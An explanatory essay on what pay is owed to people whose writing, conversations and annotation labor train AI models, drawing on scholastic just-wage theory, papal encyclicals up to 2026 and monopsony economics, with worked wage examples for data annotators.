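# What fair compensation is owed to people whose data and work train AI systems

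## Who supplies the data and work behind AI models

The question of fair compensation in AI training is what people should receive when their writing, images, conversations or paid labor go into an AI model. A model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of the examples come from people, called contributors here. Some wrote articles or posted photographs years ago for their own reasons, some typed questions into a chatbot, and some were paid to compare a chatbot's answers.

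Three lines of thought offer ways to work out what AI companies owe contributors. The oldest is the theory of the just wage, which medieval and early modern theologians developed. The second is the economic theory of monopsony, in which employers have the power to hold pay below what the work is worth. The third comes from reformers who, since the rise of large internet companies, have proposed paying the public a share of the profits from data or letting people bargain over their data as a group.

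### Three kinds of contributor

The largest group of suppliers never dealt with an AI company. Developers use programs called crawlers to copy public web pages in bulk, including reference articles, computer code, photographs and forum posts. People made this material for readers, customers or friends. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its crawler follows industry practice on such requests. But only whoever runs the site can edit that file, so someone who spent ten years giving advice on a gardening forum cannot use it to protect their own posts.

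Users are the second group. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but it leaves out business customers' data by default. In return for their data, users get the service, often for free. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) treats this as an exchange in its own right, in which users give up data rights through provisions buried in the terms of service.

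Data workers are paid to label, rate, write or check material for training or testing a model. Those who label or rate are called annotators. Anthropic works with such workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model behave badly. Of the three groups, only data workers know in advance that they are supplying an AI company and agree to a price.

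One person can belong to all three groups. A nurse who once wrote a blog post on dressing a burn might now ask ChatGPT for recipes and rate medical answers for a data company in the evenings. Each of her contributions would be on different terms.

### One model, from web pages to assistant

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training material, using a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. A token is a word or part of one, and a novel has about 100,000 tokens, so the text is equivalent to at least 100 million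 novels.

Much of this data is used in the first stage, pretraining, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token in a text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) after each error. The web material comes partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and partly from OpenAI's own crawler. The collection period goes back to about March 2013, nearly ten years before ChatGPT existed, so people posting then could not have considered that their words would be used this way.

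A model that has only been pretrained converses oddly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had gone through the later stages of training answered in two sentences.

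Users and data workers contribute mostly to those later stages, together called post-training. OpenAI lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex among the training data for Astra, subject to users' privacy settings. It also lists data created by OpenAI and its vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage data workers for AI developers. This data includes examples of real office work made with "experienced professionals". OpenAI doesn't name the vendors in the summary or say how many people were involved.

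That vagueness is normal. AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies the accountability of AI companies, found 39 of these summaries and judged about 20 others missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The official form asks for the web domains that developers crawled, but no developer had named specific sites. OpenAI's summary for Astra, published a month later, gives categories such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. Any rule that pays creators according to what they supplied needs a list of what they supplied, and no such list is public.

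### How one person's rating changes a model

Developers can use ratings in several ways. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI does not publish Astra's full recipe, but its InstructGPT model of 2022 set the standard version, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among that model's training material. The method works like this:

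1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request. A rater reads both, following the developer's instructions, and marks A as better.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores stands for the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. In the usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, that chance is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Say the reward model starts by scoring A at 1 and B at 2. It then puts the chance that the rater picks A at about 27%.
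3. The rater did pick A, so training moves the reward model's parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. The worse the prediction, the harder the push. Here it is proportional to 0.73, the probability that the reward model had wrongly given to B. Thousands of other comparisons push on the same parameters.
4. The language model now answers a fresh batch of requests and the reward model scores the results. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

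Raters take no part in the last step. The nurse's judgment of two answers on burns, which took her a few minutes, affects replies to questions she never saw, for as long as the developer uses the model. Her influence is mixed with everyone else's, so nobody can inspect the finished model and identify her share.

Developers increasingly also use rubrics, scoring guides like those teachers use for essays, so raters are no longer the only people whose judgment steers this stage. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how the scoring works. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge (often another AI model) scores the answer on each one. The weighted sum becomes the reward. A guide for the burn question might give 5 points for cooling the burn with running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer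 that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10.

AI models can write rubrics too, but they still depend on experts' work. In experiments on medical and scientific questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that one generic rubric for all questions did worse than a rubric written for each question. Model-written rubrics also matched human preferences better when the model had a reference answer to work from. The expert's work therefore moves to an earlier stage. An expert writes one good answer, a model uses it to write a rubric, and a machine applies that rubric to as many attempts as the developer wants.

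Lambert reports that AI has replaced part of the human work in training models. Models now write most of the example answers that people once wrote. For comparisons between answers, academic studies find AI-generated data about as good as human data, yet the leading companies still treat human preferences as an advantage over their rivals. People remain essential for the hardest tasks and for establishing which answers are correct.

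### From the developer to the worker

AI companies rarely employ their own raters and instead buy ratings from vendors. In the typical contract for comparisons that Lambert describes, the developer and the vendor agree on a price and detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. About $500,000 is a small deal. The developer sets the total budget, the quality standard and the deadline.

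The vendor decides how much of that money reaches workers. Outsourcing firms such as Appen and Sama typically employ or contract staff to work for a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker and Scale AI offer tasks online to large pools of independent contractors. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, a platform takes a fee for coordination, quality control and liability and pays annotators out of the rest. For expert work, the buyer usually pays an hourly rate plus a markup for the platform. On an open marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, the client posts a price per task and workers choose whether to accept it.

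Supply chains can have many more links than this. For *Where does AI come from?* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed data workers in France, Madagascar and Latin America. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, an American technology company, used a Chinese platform. The platform had posted the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor, while an Italian contractor handled daily management. The fieldwork ended in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, but more recent evidence also shows many intermediaries. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

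Formally, the vendor or subcontractor sets the wage. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have argued that the vendor is the employer. Tubaro and colleagues are skeptical of this division because the company at the top still dictates standards and priorities. Silva describes how Appen's American workers on a Google project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining and organizing. A year later Google, which supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue, ended the contract, citing efficiency. The record doesn't prove that the raise caused the decision, but a vendor that can lose nearly a third of its revenue at once has little room to pay more than its competitors.

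Lambert, who helped build the open model Tülu 3, describes vendors that hold the stronger bargaining position, are short of workers, choose their customers and sometimes deliver late. The two accounts are consistent because bargaining power depends on the size of the buyer. Vendors favor big budgets and famous names, so a small laboratory waits while a large one can dictate terms. Large laboratories could also use that leverage to raise pay. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair compensation and that its procurement contracts cover worker wellness standards, but it publishes no pay rate alongside that commitment.

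### Wages, license fees and dividends

Contributors can receive money in three forms. A wage pays for work, by the hour or by the task, and stops when the work does. A license fee pays the owner of an existing work or dataset for letting a developer use it on agreed terms, often for a set period. A data dividend goes to the public at large and comes from charges on companies that profit from data or AI.

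Each form of compensation requires different information. An employer can calculate a wage from hours and a rate. A license requires an identifiable owner with the power to refuse, which tends to exclude individual creators because publishers and platforms usually hold the rights or the access. Only seven of the 24 large deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. A dividend requires only the size of the charge and a list of people to pay, not a record of who contributed what.

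Data is hard to price because it is what economists call non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. If OpenAI trains on the nurse's blog post, Anthropic can train on it too, and her readers can still read it. But she can sell each hour of her evenings to only one vendor. Sellers often justify a price by what they give up, and by that reasoning the nurse has a clear claim for her evenings and a weak one for her post. Someone who thinks the price should depend on the benefit to the buyer will reach a different answer. Her ratings are also non-rival, so a developer can reuse them for its next model without buying more of her time.

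Data can be copied without being used up, but sharing it can make it less valuable. Buyers pay more for exclusive access because a dataset gives them less of an edge once competitors have it, and a test question loses its value as a test once it leaks into training data.

### What "owed" can mean

A developer can owe a contributor something in three senses, and often owes it in one sense but not another. The first sense is legal. Contracts, minimum wage laws and copyright create obligations that courts can enforce, and these obligations vary by country.

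The second concerns justice between the parties, which depends on whether what one side gave matches what it got. The two can fail to match even when both sides signed and nobody broke a law. If the nurse accepted a very low rate because she had no other work that month, the contract is valid, but the exchange may still be unfair.

The third is about good public policy, which considers the effects on everyone, not only the two parties. A government that wants the gains spread widely might tax AI companies and pay every resident, including people who never wrote anything online. The same reasoning can count against paying a contributor with a fair complaint, if finding and paying millions of creators would cost more than the payments were worth.

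People arguing about AI and pay often answer a claim about one standard of fair pay with a reply about another. Silva reported that none of four data work vendors assessed by Fairwork, a research project that grades working conditions, guaranteed a living wage, meaning enough to live on decently. Appen responded that it now pays all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. That meets the legal benchmark but doesn't settle whether the benchmark is high enough.

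## The scholastic just wage and its modern successors

Long before minimum wage laws existed, the scholastics, who taught theology and law in European universities from the Middle Ages to the seventeenth century, asked when a buyer or employer still owed money after both sides had agreed on a price. Priests put the same question to merchants and masters in confession, so the answers had to be practical.

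Popes since 1891 have revised the scholastic theory of the just wage to base it on the worker's needs, and in May 2026 Leo XIV applied it to the people who label data for AI. In both the old and new versions, a worker's consent doesn't make a wage fair. But the two versions set the fair wage differently, and for an annotator paid $2 an hour, the difference can be as large as her whole wage.

### Equal value on both sides

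Later scholastics built on Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Italian friar. He discussed prices in a part of his *Summa Theologiae* about cheating (in English, New Advent's *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*). He reasoned that people trade because each needs something the other has. Since trade exists for the benefit of both, it shouldn't burden one more than the other, so a contract should keep "equality of thing and thing". Selling something for more than it is worth is unjust, and so is buying it for less.

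Aquinas applies the same rule to wages. He does so in Question 114 of an earlier part of the *Summa*, while asking whether human beings can earn anything from God. He describes a wage as a kind of price for work, with the worker as seller and the employer as buyer, and he counts paying it as an act of justice, just like paying a just price for goods.

Aquinas allowed a seller to charge more than the usual price if he would suffer a loss by parting with the thing. If a mule usually sells for 10 coins, but its owner would lose 4 coins' worth of grain without it at harvest, he may ask 14. Even if a stranded traveler would pay 30 to get home, the owner may not ask more than 14, because the traveler's need belongs to the traveler and "no man should sell what is not his". The traveler may add something out of gratitude, but he doesn't owe it.

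Under this rule, a company that makes a fortune from a nurse's ratings used to train AI owes her nothing extra for that reason. But just as a seller can't raise the price because the buyer is desperate, an employer can't cut the wage because the worker is desperate. Aquinas spelled out only the seller's side, and his Spanish successors applied the rule to buyers and employers.

Aquinas wrote that the just price is an estimate and that a small difference either way does no harm. Roman law provided a remedy only when a price was wrong by more than half, and he accepted that human law has to leave many wrongs unpunished. But he held that, in conscience, whoever gains from an unequal bargain must compensate the other side if the loss is considerable.

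### The price in the market square

Aquinas said little about how to find out what a thing is worth. Most later scholastics held that it is worth what people generally pay for it in an open market, a standard they called common estimation. Cendejas Bueno, in *Justice and Just Price in Francisco de Vitoria's Commentary on Summa Theologica*, follows the idea through the lectures of Vitoria, a Dominican who taught at Salamanca in the sixteenth century. For Vitoria the just price of a thing is "what it is worth in the market square", whatever the seller's costs, and a merchant who paid too much for his stock has no right to charge buyers more to recover the loss.

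Vitoria trusted the market price only where there are many buyers and many sellers, because each side can then deal with someone else and neither can exploit the other's need. This is close to what economists call a competitive wage. He held that a sole buyer may not take advantage of a seller who has to sell, and that buyers who agree among themselves to hold prices down commit fraud and must pay the money back.

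When there is no trustworthy market price, somebody has to work out a price by reasoning. Where few people trade, Vitoria told them to consider the seller's expenses, labor and risk, and the scarcity of the goods, a list he took from the Tübingen scholar Conrad Summenhart. Where many sellers face one buyer or a few, as workers often do, he left the price to the "discretion of an honest man".

Summenhart's explanation of how labor creates value suits data work. Blank (2019), in *Value, Justice, and Presumption in the Late Scholastic Controversy over Price Regulation*, reports that Summenhart borrowed an example from the thirteenth-century theologian Henry of Ghent. A man at a horse market knows horses so well that everyone trusts his judgment. When he picks out a horse as worth its price, the assurance he gives buyers makes it worth somewhat more, even though he hasn't touched it. Summenhart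 concluded that costs, labor and risks add value when they are useful to the buyer or the community. A nurse who tells an AI developer which of two answers about burns is sound adds value in much the same way.

Even in a good market, scholastics treated the just price as a range with a low, a middle and a high price, and a deal anywhere between the extremes was fair. Blank notes a consensus among historians that Molina, Lessius and Lugo, three Jesuits whose works appeared between the 1590s and the 1640s, put the just price within a certain range of the common market price, as long as nobody had used force, fraud, collusion, monopoly or an artificial shortage to move it. Lugo thought that only God knows the exact just price, and Machado (2026) finds that he based common estimation on how useful people judge a thing to be.

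The law could also set a price. Vitoria thought a legal price was binding in conscience if it fell within the range that common estimation would have given or that an honest accounting of costs would support. By that standard, Appen's reply about minimum wages is respectable if lawmakers set the minimum with care.

Common estimation depends on a place, and online work has no obvious one. Medieval writers meant the usual price in the town where the sale happens, and the sixteenth-century jurist Diego de Covarrubias accepted that wheat cost more in the Americas than in Spain. But an annotator in Nairobi and one in Ohio can label the same photograph for the same client. If the market is Nairobi, the just wage is the usual wage there. If the market is everyone who can log in, the just wage is a single worldwide figure, probably above the usual wage in Nairobi and below what workers in Ohio expect.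 Scholastic texts contain no rule for choosing between these two markets.

The standard also works only for goods that people trade often. *On Buying and Selling* (Lessius, 2007), a translation of a work from 1605, has a separate question on gems, falcons, exotic birds and ancient paintings, which may have no common price. Much of the material that developers have collected from the web, such as ten years of advice on a gardening forum, had no common price either.

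Vitoria also held that traders earn a profit when they move goods, store them or break them into smaller lots, but that a trader who buys from people bringing goods into the city and resells them unchanged at a higher price should be driven out of the country. Data vendors often provide real services, such as training and quality checks. Tubaro and colleagues traced a chain from an American client to a French worker with four firms in between. Vitoria would have asked what each firm did to earn its share.

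### Consent given under need

Workers agree to nearly every unfair wage, so the scholastics had to decide how much that agreement counts. They used Aristotle's category of acts that are partly voluntary and partly not. His example was a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. The captain chooses to do this, but nobody would in good weather. Accepting a bargain out of need can also be such an act.

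Vitoria applied this to pay. A master who gives his servant less than half the just wage has to make up the difference, even if the servant agreed, because the servant may have agreed out of need. But Vitoria thought that someone who overpays for a luxury such as an ornament, without fear, need or deception, has suffered no wrong, and the seller can keep the money.

Antoninus, a fifteenth-century archbishop of Florence, observed that workers usually need to reach an agreement more than employers do, and so accept less than the common wage. But according to Cendejas Bueno, he didn't conclude that workers could lawfully band together to raise wages.

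Melchor de Soria, writing in 1627 about bread in a bad harvest, took the argument furthest. He argued that hungry people have to buy today while rich owners with full barns can wait, so the resulting price is "violent" and the two sides' agreement to it is not evidence of what bread is worth. According to Blank, Soria concluded that a forced choice doesn't validly transfer ownership and that the seller may have to give money back. A worker with rent due is in a similar position when dealing with an employer who has a long list of applicants.

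Ignorance can undermine consent too. Aquinas wrote that if a seller mistakes gold for copper, a buyer who knows better must make up the difference. He didn't apply this rule to expected price changes. A merchant bringing wheat to a hungry town needn't announce that more is on its way, and Vitoria likewise let buyers keep quiet about a price rise they expected. By this reasoning, a company that bought a photo archive in 2015 guessing that AI would make it valuable would have done nothing wrong. A company that tells annotators they are filling in a harmless survey when they are training a commercial model looks more like the buyer of the gold.

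In this theory, a worker's need means the employer can't defend a low wage by saying the worker agreed to it. That need doesn't raise the wage the employer should have paid, which is still the common price.

### Why the wage did not have to feed the worker

Most scholastics didn't think an employer had to pay a worker enough to live on. Molina said that a master owes a servant only the just wage for the service, even if the servant can't live on it, let alone keep a family.

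If a wage is treated as a price, its justice depends on the value of what is given and received, not on who the two people are. Cendejas Bueno cites Vitoria's example that it makes no difference whether a buyer is rich or poor, as long as he pays what the thing is worth. If a buyer's poverty can't lower the price of a loaf, it is hard to see how a worker's poverty could raise the price of an hour's work, or why a servant with five children should be paid more than one with none for the same work.

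Medieval authors did mention family needs, but usually to restrain merchants. Alexander of Hales, a theologian a generation older than Aquinas, approved of trade that lets a merchant provide for himself and his family. The historian Odd Langholm, whom Blank discusses, reads such remarks as a limit on profit, not a guarantee of income.

The scholastics still thought that everyone shared a duty to keep poor people from starving. Molina opposed price controls on grain in a famine because they put the whole cost on the people who happened to own or grow it. He preferred alms, public distribution of grain and laws against hoarding. By the same reasoning, when a worker's fair wage doesn't cover her rent, the town should help her rather than make her employer pay the difference. Many economists today would agree.

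Some writers did argue for minimum prices when markets failed. Juan de Medina and Luis Mexía held that a legal price for grain in a shortage had to cover the grower's costs, labor and risk. Mexía reasoned that forgoing a profit is different from suffering a loss that stops someone from carrying on. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit contemporary of Molina, paid more attention than most to the worker as a person. But the idea that every full-time wage should be enough to live on came much later.

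### Whether the just price was simply the market price

Historians disagree about how much the scholastic just wage differed from the market wage, and the answer affects what the scholastic tradition can contribute to arguments about annotators' pay.

Nearly all the scholastics set common estimation above costs in determining the just price. For that reason Cendejas Bueno, drawing on the economic historian Raymond De Roover, rejects an older reading in which the just price repaid the seller's costs and labor, as do most specialists. The economist Joseph Schumpeter noticed that Aquinas discusses prices under the heading of fraud. He took this as a sign that Aquinas assumed a competitive market, where sellers can't charge above the going rate and so can cheat only on quality or quantity.

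*The School of Salamanca's Reconciliation of Economics and Religion* (Cesario, 2020) presents Molina, Lessius, Lugo and others as opponents of price and wage controls who held that the only just prices and wages are those set by the market.

Koehn and Wilbratte (2012) argue in *A Defense of a Thomistic Concept of the Just Price* that, for Aquinas, the just price is what a just person would agree to after considering the welfare of the other party and the community. They reject both the cost reading and the market reading. In their view, a just person wouldn't triple the price of gasoline after a hurricane, even if every other station in town had done so and drivers were willing to pay. They add that market prices reflect only the wishes of people with money to spend, so the poorest have no influence on them.

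The texts allow for all of this. Lapidus (1994) points out in *Norm, Virtue and Information* that the phrase "just price" rarely appears in the pages scholars quote most. In *Risky exchanges*, Januard (2021) finds three levels in another of Aquinas's writings, on sales with delayed payment: the norm, the market and the single deal. On this reading, a price can match the market and still fall short of the norm.

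The evidence suggests that the later scholastics accepted the market price as just only when the market worked well. Cesario is right that many of them distrusted officials who tried to improve on that price. But Vitoria rejected the going price where there were few buyers, and Soria rejected it where one side was desperate. Koehn and Wilbratte plausibly read Aquinas as tying the just price to what a just person would pay. That standard is harder to apply, because two decent people can disagree about what a just person would pay for an hour of labeling, and checking market prices would not settle the disagreement.

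### A floor beneath the contract

By the late nineteenth century, factory workers in Europe were competing for jobs in markets with plenty of employers, and many still couldn't live on what they earned. Pope Leo XIII responded in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or letter to the whole Church.

In Rerum Novarum, Leo XIII accepted that workers and employers should normally agree on pay for themselves, but he distinguished two aspects of work. A person's labor is her own, so if that were all, she could sell it for as little as she liked or give it away. But most people also have to work to stay alive. Everyone has a duty to stay alive, and the poor can do so only by earning wages. No one can sign away the means of meeting a duty, so no contract may set the wage below what a frugal worker needs. A worker who takes less because she fears something worse is a victim of force, even if nobody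 threatened her.

Vitoria and Leo XIII both corrected forced bargains, but Vitoria used the common price as the measure and Leo XIII used the cost of living. Lewarne (2026), in *From Just Price to General Equilibrium*, sees the encyclical as Aquinas's principle in industrial terms. It only partly matches that principle, because Aquinas compared the wage with the work, while Leo XIII also compared it with the worker's needs.

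Pius XI added detail forty years later, during the Depression, in *Quadragesimo Anno*. He said explicitly that the wage should support a family as well as the worker. He praised employers who had tried raising pay as a worker's family grew, which would mean different wages for the same job. He also listed limits. A firm doesn't have to pay wages that would ruin it, though bad management is no excuse for low pay. Wages that are too high or too low can also cost people their jobs.

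Pius XI also argued that if a business can't afford a just wage because its customers force it to sell too cheaply, the customers share the guilt for the low pay. His argument could apply to a data vendor with one very large client.

The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, now combines these points. Its paragraph on wages, quoted in Public Discourse (2019), lists as factors the needs of the worker and family, the worker's role and productivity, the state of the business and the common good. The paragraph adds that "Agreement between the parties is not sufficient to justify morally the amount". It doesn't weight the factors, so two people could apply it honestly to the same job and arrive at different wages.

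Lewarne suggests treating the living wage as a floor. Economics explains why a job pays what it does, and moral teaching identifies the level below which pay violates the worker's dignity. On this view, the popes don't need a rival theory of prices, and a government could fully accept the floor and still have to ask economists whether to reach it with a minimum wage, a tax credit or stronger unions.

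### Leo XIV on data and data workers

Leo XIV placed himself in this tradition with *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on protecting human beings in the age of AI, published for the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He treats the people who label data quite differently from the people whose data companies collect.

In paragraph 109, he says that solidarity obliges us to recognize the "hidden, often exploited workers" who keep algorithms running. In paragraph 173, he writes that millions of people label data, train models and moderate content, often looking at disturbing material. He adds that many are young, that most of those are women, and that they work in demanding conditions for "minimal wages". He puts this under a heading about new forms of slavery, alongside trafficking victims and children who crush ore for electronics.

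That is a severe classification, and he cites no study to support it. Data workers' pay varies widely by country and task, and a doctor who checks medical answers for a good hourly rate has little in common with a child in a mine. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. He objects that companies celebrate AI's benefits while hiding the people who bear the burden of producing them, and this applies to any badly paid annotator.

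In paragraph 179, he says that technology companies should make their supply chains more transparent, so that "no competitive advantage is built upon hidden exploitation", and that companies and investors should check in advance for harm to workers. He gives no wage or formula. But his emphasis on supply chains counters the argument Google and Meta have made in court that wages are the vendor's responsibility because the vendor is the employer. If a developer gets its competitive advantage from a low price for data, it shares in the injustice even if a vendor employs the workers.

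He treats data differently. "Data is the product of many contributors", he writes in paragraph 108, and he concludes that nobody should treat it as something to sell off or entrust to a select few. He wants regulation of private ownership and new ways to manage data as a common good. In paragraph 178 he describes a new colonialism that takes health records, genetic maps and population data from poor regions, often in the name of aid or research. He compares such data to rare earths. He wants individuals to get back the data that describes them and the power to decide how it is used, "by whom and for whose benefit".

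He doesn't ask for payment to contributors in either paragraph. A village whose medical records helped train a diagnostic model might, on his view, deserve a say over the model and access to the treatments it leads to. Paying each villager could even conflict with his view, because it would sell something that belongs to everyone, so he offers little support for individual license fees. In scholastic terms, he treats labeling as an exchange between two parties and data as a shared good, where the question is how to distribute the benefits.

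He also doesn't accept that a later payout can make up for bad pay. In paragraph 162, he argues that justice applies to every stage of economic activity and can't be left to governments to restore after companies have made their money. He writes that financial help for the poor can't be the only response, because the aim is for people to live with dignity through their own work. So even a generous dividend for the whole public wouldn't settle what a company owes its annotators.

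### An annotator on $2 an hour

Leo XIV insists that Catholic social teaching is "not a handbook of principles and norms to be applied". Still, anyone who wants an amount has to ask questions in some order, and the scholastic and papal texts together suggest these four:

1. **Is the market open?** Count the employers the worker could realistically go to, and check that they haven't fixed pay between them. If there are too few, ignore the going rate and have a fair-minded judge weigh the labor, expenses and risk.
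2. **What is the common price?** Find what employers usually pay for this work, in this place, at this time. It will be a range.
3. **Did need or fraud bend consent?** If hardship or deception made the worker accept less than the range, the employer owes the difference.
4. **Does the wage support life?** Compare a full-time wage with the cost of a modest life for a worker and family. If it falls short, the employer owes the gap, as far as the business can bear it.

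Vitoria would have stopped after the question about consent. Leo XIII and Pius XI add the one about the cost of living.

Suppose a woman earns $2 an hour drawing boxes around cars and pedestrians in photographs, or $320 for a 160-hour month. Ten companies in her city hire for this work, and all pay between $1.80 and $2.20 an hour without colluding. Nobody misled her about the job. She took it because her rent was due, but the company pays her what it pays everyone, so it hasn't used her need to pay her less. On the market reading, she has received the just wage and the company owes her nothing more.

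If a modest life for a family in that city costs $640 a month and her wage is the family's only income, she needs to earn $4 an hour. On the living-wage reading, the company owes her another $2 an hour, or $320 a month, even though she signed the contract. Both readings use the same facts about her pay and consent, but they differ on whether her cost of living counts.

Whether the company can afford a $4 wage depends on what it charges. If the client pays $8 for each hour of labeling and the company's other costs are $3, a $4 wage still leaves a dollar. If the client pays only $4.50 and other costs are $2, the same wage would lose the company $1.50 an hour, and the company would close. Under Pius XI's rule, the next question is whether the client used its size to force the price down. If it did, the client shares responsibility for the missing $2.

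The ten companies may also all sell to the same American developer, which sets what it will pay for an hour of labeling. The worker can then choose among ten employers, but her labor has only one real buyer, so Vitoria's condition fails and the market reading does not support $2. A fair-minded judge would have to set her hourly wage, probably by looking at similar work in an open market. If routine clerical jobs in the city pay $3, she is owed about a dollar an hour more, plus something if she pays for her own computer and electricity. Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries serving five technology companies, so whether the condition holds can depend on whether one counts the intermediaries or the technology companies.

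The case is harder if the ten companies are truly independent but operate in a city where half the adults have no work. Employers compete, so Vitoria's condition holds, but they can wait for workers, while the workers can't wait for wages. Soria saw the same imbalance in the bread market. If competition between employers is enough to protect workers, $2 is just and it is up to the government to remedy her poverty. If it isn't, the workers' need has itself produced the going rate, and a hundred companies paying $2 would be no better evidence that the wage is just than one company paying it. The scholastics never settled this question for wages. Leo XIII later did so by decree, but readers who don't share his premise about the duty to preserve life will want another reason to accept his answer.

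The living-wage reading works best for full-time jobs, but much labeling is part-time. A student who labels for five hours a week doesn't need the work to support her, and no realistic hourly rate could make five hours support a family. The usual solution is to pay everyone the hourly rate that would support a family if the job were full-time. That rate depends on a hypothetical full-time worker, and Vitoria's opponents could have made much the same objection to common estimation. The solution is practical, though, because the employer needs to know only the local cost of living, not who has children or a second job.

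Employers will also say that at $4 they would move the work to a cheaper city or automate it, and that $2 is better than nothing. Pius XI accepted that wages can be high enough to harm workers. But on his terms an employer has to show that paying $4 would eliminate jobs, and the evidence includes the finances of both the vendor and its client.

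## Monopsony: how employers can pay less than the work is worth

An employer who warns that $4 an hour would destroy jobs implies that an hour of work is worth less than $4 to it. That would probably be true if many employers competed hard for each worker, because they would bid pay up to what an hour of work brings in, and any further raise would lose them money. But few workers quit as soon as their pay drops by a few cents. An employer whose workers mostly stay can pay them less than their work brings in, and may be able to afford a raise without cutting jobs.

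The economist Joan Robinson introduced the term monopsony for this power in 1933. The word comes from the Greek for "single buyer," and economists long pictured a town with one mill. The research review *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) uses a broader definition that Robinson also favored. An employer has monopsony power if it could cut pay without losing all its workers, however many competitors it has.

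### How the employer picks a wage

Economists measure monopsony power by the labor supply elasticity, the percentage change in an employer's supply of workers when it changes pay by one percent. The lower the elasticity, the more power the employer has. If the elasticity is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workforce.

Suppose each hour of labeling adds $30 to a vendor's revenue, and the number of hours that workers offer depends on the wage:

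w = 10 + 0.1L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of hours a week. Nobody works for $10. The vendor gets 100 hours at $20 and 200 hours at $30, and it pays everyone the same rate.

To get one hour more than 100, the vendor has to raise its rate by 10 cents for every hour, including the 100 it already had, which adds $10. With the $20 for the hour itself, the new hour costs about $30. Since it brings in only $30, the vendor gains nothing by growing further. It stops at 100 hours, pays $20 an hour and makes a profit of $1,000 a week.

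With many vendors in the same market, a $20 wage wouldn't last. A rival could offer $21, attract the workers and still make $9 an hour. Bidding would continue until the wage reached the competitive level of $30, at which workers would offer 200 hours.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. An extra hour costs the employer the wage w plus the raise on existing hours, L × (change in w ÷ change in L). By the definition of the elasticity e, that second part equals w/e. The employer hires until the cost of an extra hour, w(1 + 1/e), equals V, the revenue the hour adds. Rearranged, that is:

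w = V × e/(1 + e)

At $20, a raise of $1 (5%) brings the vendor 10 more hours (10%), so e is 2 and the formula gives a wage of 30 × 2/3 = $20. If everyone would leave after the smallest cut, e is infinite and the worker gets the full $30. The markdown is the gap between V and w, which is $10 in the first case.

A legal minimum of $25 changes the vendor's calculation. It can no longer save money by staying small, because every hour costs $25 until it has hired all 150 hours that workers offer at that rate. Each of those hours brings in $30, so it hires them all. Pay and employment both go up, and the money comes out of profit:

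| | Hourly wage | Hours a week | Paid to workers | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopsony | $20 | 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $25 minimum | $25 | 150 | $3,750 | $750 |
| Competition | $30 | 200 | $6,000 | $0 |

Above $30, the vendor would lose money on every hour of work and hire nobody. So the harm Pius XI feared from excessive wages begins at $30 in this market, and a vendor paying $20 can't use it to justify that wage.

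### Why workers stay

Caldwell and colleagues describe a worker's choice in steps. She knows about some of the available jobs, picks the one she likes best, and takes it if she prefers it to not working. Employers can gain power at each step.

Searching for work takes time, so most people compare only a few jobs. An annotator who has heard of two vendors will leave an underpaying one only if the other pays more. Experiments with job applications have found that some employers call back Black applicants less often than white ones. Having fewer offers to compare can lower Black workers' pay even at companies that don't discriminate.

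Jobs also differ in ways that matter more to some people than to others. One annotator can't stand violent images, another wants to work at night, and a third likes medical questions. If a vendor cuts pay by a dollar, it loses only the workers who had another job in mind that they liked nearly as much. The vendor can't tell who they are, so it sets one wage for everyone and accepts that some will leave. Caldwell and colleagues think such differences are probably the main source of monopsony power.

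The classic source of monopsony power is a shortage of employers. In a standard model, the labor supply elasticity an employer faces is the market's elasticity divided by the employer's share of the jobs. If a 1% raise across a city draws 0.5% more people into labeling, a vendor with a quarter of the jobs faces an elasticity of 2, which gives a wage of $20 in the example. A vendor with all of the jobs faces an elasticity of 0.5, and the wage falls to $10.

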